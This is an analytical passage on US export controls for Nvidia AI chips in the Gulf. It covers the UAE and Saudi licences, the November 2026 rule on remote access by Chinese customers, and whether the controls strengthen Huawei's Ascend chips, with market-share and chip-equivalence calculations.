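Huang's claim is strongest for the UAE government. Its agencies are on the approved list, and the April deadline does not apply to them. A ministry could install several thousand GB300s in its own building, adapt an open model to Emirati Arabic and law, and control both the chips and the model. This would need a tiny fraction of a 5-gigawatt campus's capacity.

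Washington could still refuse to let such a ministry buy new chips, and the harm would depend on how quickly its installed chips became outdated. Nvidia's customers replace equipment every few years to keep up with competitors, so an owner that can't get newer chips falls behind gradually. That may be tolerable for a government that only wants a reliable system for its own records, but it would make business nearly impossible for a company that wants to rent computing power to the world's leading AI developers.

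### Diversion, Chinese customers and a crypto company

Critics of the Gulf deals raise three concerns, each with different evidence: that the chips will be shipped on to China, that Chinese companies will use them in the Gulf, and that Trump's private interests influenced the terms.

In May 2025, Huang said that there was no evidence of diversion and that a rack of Nvidia's newest chips weighs nearly two tons. The weight matters because a rack is much harder to smuggle than a box of graphics cards, and an inspector can easily check whether several hundred racks are still in their data centre. His claim that there was no evidence was weaker even then, given the Singapore prosecution over $390 million worth of servers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that Washington has since investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and official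 Nvidia partner, over suspicions that it helped China obtain restricted chips. Neither case shows that chips have leaked from the Gulf, but together they show that the problem can involve large, apparently respectable buyers.

The weight of a rack does nothing to prevent remote access. Freifeld reports that G42's earlier licences were contentious within the US government partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the July rule left no further opportunity for that debate. The rule's most important drawback seems to be that, without licence applications, sceptical officials in other departments no longer have a regular chance to object or ask for conditions.

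The UAE replies that it has earned this trust. Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, described the upgrade as recognition of the country's export control and compliance framework, Varghese reports. The administration also pointed to the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. G42's removal of Chinese equipment, which it promised in its deal with Microsoft, supports this view somewhat. But the promise concerned G42's suppliers, and a company can stop buying from Huawei and still sell to Chinese customers.

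Senator Warren questioned the administration's motives on the day of the July rule, saying that the "UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" (Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman) had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

A stake of that size ties the president's family financially to the man whose companies benefit most from the rule, but it does not prove that the tie led to the rule. The UAE was already a Major Defense Partner under President Biden, and its part in the Iran war would have given any administration a reason to favour it. The conflict of interest matters mostly because the case for the exemption relies heavily on assurances about Emirati safeguards from officials who work for a president with money at stake. Congress therefore has good reason to ask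 for the inspection records.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption considerably. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

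The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence. The bureau will consider applications case by case. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.

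Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP. In chips, that is:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips
- GB200: 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

The GB300 is at least as fast as the GB200, so the limit for the chips now going to the Gulf is at most 300, which is under 1% of 35,000.

A Chinese customer with 758 H100s, which is below the limit, could train the 70-billion-weight model in about eight months. Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, would take more than ten years. The limit therefore allows research and modest commercial use but is too low for a customer to match the leading laboratories from a single site.

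The rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's work between two of its buildings. A customer might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated companies. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but running many copies of a finished model would be much easier.

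The new remote access control applies in the UAE despite the July exemption, because it is in part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular uses and users. BIS specified in July that a place on the approved list does not override those restrictions. G42 can import GB300s without a licence for its Emirati or American customers, but it needs one if it knows that the chips will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The same is true of Microsoft or Oracle in Abu Dhabi.

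In Saudi Arabia the November rule adds to an existing licence requirement. The kingdom is in group D:4, so an exporter already needs a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever the customers are, and BIS can ask about Chinese users when it reviews the application. The rule also covers what Humain does with its chips afterwards. The rule has a separate licence requirement for countries with a high risk of diversion, which lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but no Gulf state.

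Operators already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nvidia warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements significant but contestable, so the first disputes may concern services that operators believed were lawful when they sold them.

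The rule answers the strongest security objection to the Gulf deals, but enforcing it will be harder than counting server racks. Data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, including those that rent through a reseller or a newly formed company in Dubai. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The UAE has more to lose from a lower status than Saudi Arabia does, so Abu Dhabi has good reason to police G42's customers itself.

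### Gulf sales after Huang

Huang resigned a week before the rule took effect, and Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments, but would lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, pay more attention to how buyers use the chips, and make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

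Congress may matter more than Nvidia's choice of a successor. In November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several chip control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence policy bill. Humain is more vulnerable than G42 if opinion in Washington hardens, because it still needs a licence for each new purchase. Its October programme could fit within the 2025 authorisation if the limit of 35,000 applied to Humain alone, but the 600,000 chips it said it wanted would need many more approvals.

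## Whether export controls strengthen Huawei

On 21 May 2025, eight days after Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Huang told reporters at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, that limits on chip sales to China had backfired. "The export control was a failure," he said. SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports that he put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 50%, down from nearly 95% when Joe Biden became president. He said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development". RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025) reports that he also criticised the "fundamental assumptions" behind the AI Diffusion Rule. This criticism extended his argument about China to the rest of the world.

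Huang was still citing the 95% figure a year later, in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and by then he called his Chinese competitors "giants". His argument combines three claims:

- Countries that cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's.
- Nvidia's lost sales in China give Huawei money and move programmers to Huawei's software.
- American controls push the Chinese government to support domestic chips.

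Only the claim about other countries bears directly on whether Washington should allow chip sales to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Someone could accept both claims about China and still want strict limits in the Gulf. Those claims matter indirectly, because if Huawei grows strong at home, it may later have more to export.

### What Huawei could sell in the Gulf

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers for its AI chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei was offering its older Ascend 910B chips in quantities "in the low thousands", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which carried the story. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently made deals for well over a million chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD. The Jerusalem Post reported that nobody had finalised a purchase from Huawei and that parties in the UAE had shown no interest.

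Stan (2026) explains in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei offered the 910B because it could not make enough of the better 910C. Huawei designs its chips but depends on Chinese factories to make them, and export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly, and Washington restricted sales of that memory to China in December 2024.

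In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese customers. His estimate now looks too low. The research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2025 alone, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Kessler's and IDC's figures may not be comparable, since shipments can come from stock and may include weaker chips. But Kessler was right about where the chips would go. Stan reports that as of late August 2026, nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips.

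Whether Huawei could replace a refused Nvidia order depends on how its chips compare with Nvidia's. Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's newest series, the Ascend 950, is by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100. On that basis, it takes about 2.5 Ascends to match one GB300. Stan rates the Ascends lower, equating 2,008 of them with "a few hundred" top Nvidia processors, or about five to one if "a few hundred" means 400. The table applies both ratios to the Gulf's orders and plans, on the assumption that Huawei keeps shipping about 95,000 chips a month, its average for the first half of 2026.

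| Order or plan | Nvidia chips | Ascend chips needed | Months of Huawei's shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed for G42 and Humain, if 35,000 in total | 35,000 | 88,000–175,000 | 1–2 |
| Stargate UAE | 320,000 | 800,000–1.6 million | 8–17 |
| Humain's intended purchases | 600,000 | 1.5–3 million | 16–31 |

These estimates overstate Huawei's capacity, because some of the chips IDC counted were probably weaker than the 950. Even so, by 2026 Huawei could plausibly have replaced the chips Washington had licensed, which it could not have done when the Gulf deals began. Replacing all the chips in the full plans would have left Chinese companies short for many months, and demand in China already exceeds supply. American officials who mainly want to slow Chinese AI might not mind Huawei exporting Ascend chips to Saudi Arabia, since Chinese laboratories could then not use them.

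Huawei's bid in Egypt is the best recent test of the claim about other countries. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered the Egyptian government 1,408 chips from its 950 series for training models and another 600 from the same series or older for running them. The US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Vivian Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) recounts that after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology. At Kress's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, 200 megawatts of Nvidia's newest equipment would cost about $8 billion, far more than the announced price. But $1 billion would still buy roughly 8,000 chips, several times what Huawei had offered.

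Supporters of exports can fairly say that Huawei was ready to step in and that Washington had to respond. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that turning the Gulf away would push it towards China. Soliman (2026) also defends the Gulf approvals in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, arguing that clear standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology. A sceptic can reply that Egypt chose Nvidia when it had the choice, and that a bid for 2,008 chips does not justify approving hundreds of thousands elsewhere without conditions.

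Malaysia may be a harder case for the sceptics. It is considering Huawei's 910C for a $494 million sovereign AI programme meant to keep national data under domestic control, but has not announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). That purpose is close to what Huang recommended in Dubai. A government that takes his advice seriously may reasonably prefer chips without American licence conditions, even if they are slower.

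Chinese technology is already common in the Gulf, but mostly in forms other than AI chips. Vivian Lee cites a tracker listing dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many for surveillance and smart cities. The largest contract with public terms was a $206 million joint venture. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) also points to cheap, open Chinese models, which CSIS had raised as a risk.

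### Money and software

American export restrictions shrank Nvidia's business in China. After Washington restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, the last of which was the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). In June the company dropped China from its financial forecasts.

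Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in fiscal 2025, and Huang thought the market could become much larger. He has often complained that Washington forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's entire research and development budget for 2024 was about $25 billion, half that amount. But its revenue that year was nearly $120 billion, mostly from telecoms equipment and phones, so it could have paid for chip development without Nvidia's former customers.

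Huawei also cannot earn money from chips it is unable to make. IDC's figures give a rough idea of how much of the gap it filled. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier:

- Nvidia's shipments a year earlier: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million
- Nvidia's decline: about 530,000
- Huawei's increase: 572,000 − 300,000 = at most 272,000

Even if every additional Ascend chip replaced one from Nvidia, Huawei offset only about half of the decline. Smaller Chinese suppliers, most of which also grew, offset some of the rest.

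How much Huawei gains from keeping Nvidia out of China depends on whether it was short of customers or short of chips. If Huawei already sells every Ascend it can make, Nvidia's absence does not increase the number it sells this year, though it may let Huawei charge more. It also makes a new factory a safer investment, because the owners can count on customers who have no other supplier. Huang's claim about money is therefore more convincing over five years than over one.

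Huang's argument about software is stronger. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is a large collection of tools and ready-made code for its chips. Most AI researchers work in higher-level frameworks that hide many of the differences between chips, but the fastest code and the largest training runs still need hardware-specific work. A company that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retest that code, which is a good reason to stay with Nvidia.

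Export controls can weaken this lock-in because they force Chinese engineers to do the conversion work. Once they have fixed the problems, switching is easier for the next customer. Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If Chinese developers publish open models that already run well on Ascend, a company in Riyadh could use them on Huawei's hardware without doing the conversion itself. This seems the most plausible way for a policy aimed at China to reduce Nvidia's sales in the Gulf.

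China's shift from Nvidia to domestic chips is still incomplete. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's. By July 2026 Chinese suppliers had more than half of their home market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

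Selling chips to protect the lock-in also immediately gives Chinese laboratories more computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accepted that tradeoff in July 2025, when he said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's forecast should probably reject the tradeoff, because the computing power arrives at once and the benefits of dependence take much longer.

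### Beijing's own policy

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and a second, larger one in 2019. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip that year, just after Washington began to restrict the company's access to American technology. In 2024 Beijing created a third fund of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. American controls may have increased the scale and urgency of this support.

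The controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies more. Before 2022, a company such as ByteDance had little commercial reason to buy a slower chip with worse software, whatever the government's long-term plans. Once Washington showed it could cut off supplies, such companies had good reason to want a second supplier. Huang's phrase "government support" understates this effect, which does not depend on subsidies.

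Beijing's response to the chips that Washington did allow is harder to reconcile with Huang's argument. The Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, but Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Lutnick's remark about addiction had added to Beijing's resistance. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much better chip, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

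China then restricted imports of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington's licences were understood to allow each buyer up to 100,000 H200s, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

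On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not say why it had stopped. At about $23,500 a chip, the price Anthropic's figures imply for an H100, those sales would amount to about 100,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stock in Hong Kong. Either the stock is smaller than reported or most of it was not part of those licensed sales.

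Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. If he was right, Washington cannot keep China dependent on Nvidia just by offering to sell. Huang's defenders can answer that the offer came too late, because Beijing had already learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. This is plausible, but it is a much stronger argument against imposing the controls in 2022 than for lifting them now.

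### What a fall in market share can show

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could have fallen from 95% to 50%, as Huang says it did, without Chinese suppliers selling any more chips. Suppose Chinese buyers take 95 chips from Nvidia and five from domestic suppliers. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to five and domestic sales stay the same, Nvidia's share falls to 50%. China also gets a tenth as many new chips, which an official trying to slow Chinese AI would consider a success.

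The actual case is less extreme, since IDC's figures show that Huawei's sales grew. But growth alone does not show what caused it, and Nvidia's remaining share is also uncertain. IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026, while Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, had estimated about 40% for 2025 and expected only 8% for 2026. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend was already outselling Nvidia in China, although his company admitted that the statistics were hard to gather. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, but very few can have been licensed H200s, since deliveries of those chips were still negligible in July.

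A proper test would compare Huawei's output, prices and software with what they would have been if Nvidia had been free to sell in China. It would also have to separate two kinds of export control. Limits on selling AI chips remove a competitor from Huawei's home market, while limits on selling chipmaking machines and memory restrict what Huawei can produce. Huang could be right that the chip limits help Huawei even if the two kinds of control together leave it weaker.

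Nobody can observe how Huawei would have fared under a different policy, but changes in policy offer a partial test. If orders or prices for Huawei's Ascend chips rose after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and fell when H200s arrived in the second half of 2026, that would be good evidence for Huang's argument. Beijing's import limits weaken the test because they kept most of the H200s from customers who might have chosen them over Ascends.

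Comparing countries would give better evidence about the Gulf. If licence refusals drive buyers to Huawei, its sales should appear first in Malaysia, which Washington considers a high diversion risk, then in Saudi Arabia, and last among the UAE's approved buyers. That sequence would not prove that refusals caused the sales, because the three countries also differ in wealth and in their relations with Beijing. But if a Saudi company placed a large order for Huawei's Ascend chips just after losing an Nvidia licence, the purchase would be hard to explain by anything other than the lost licence.
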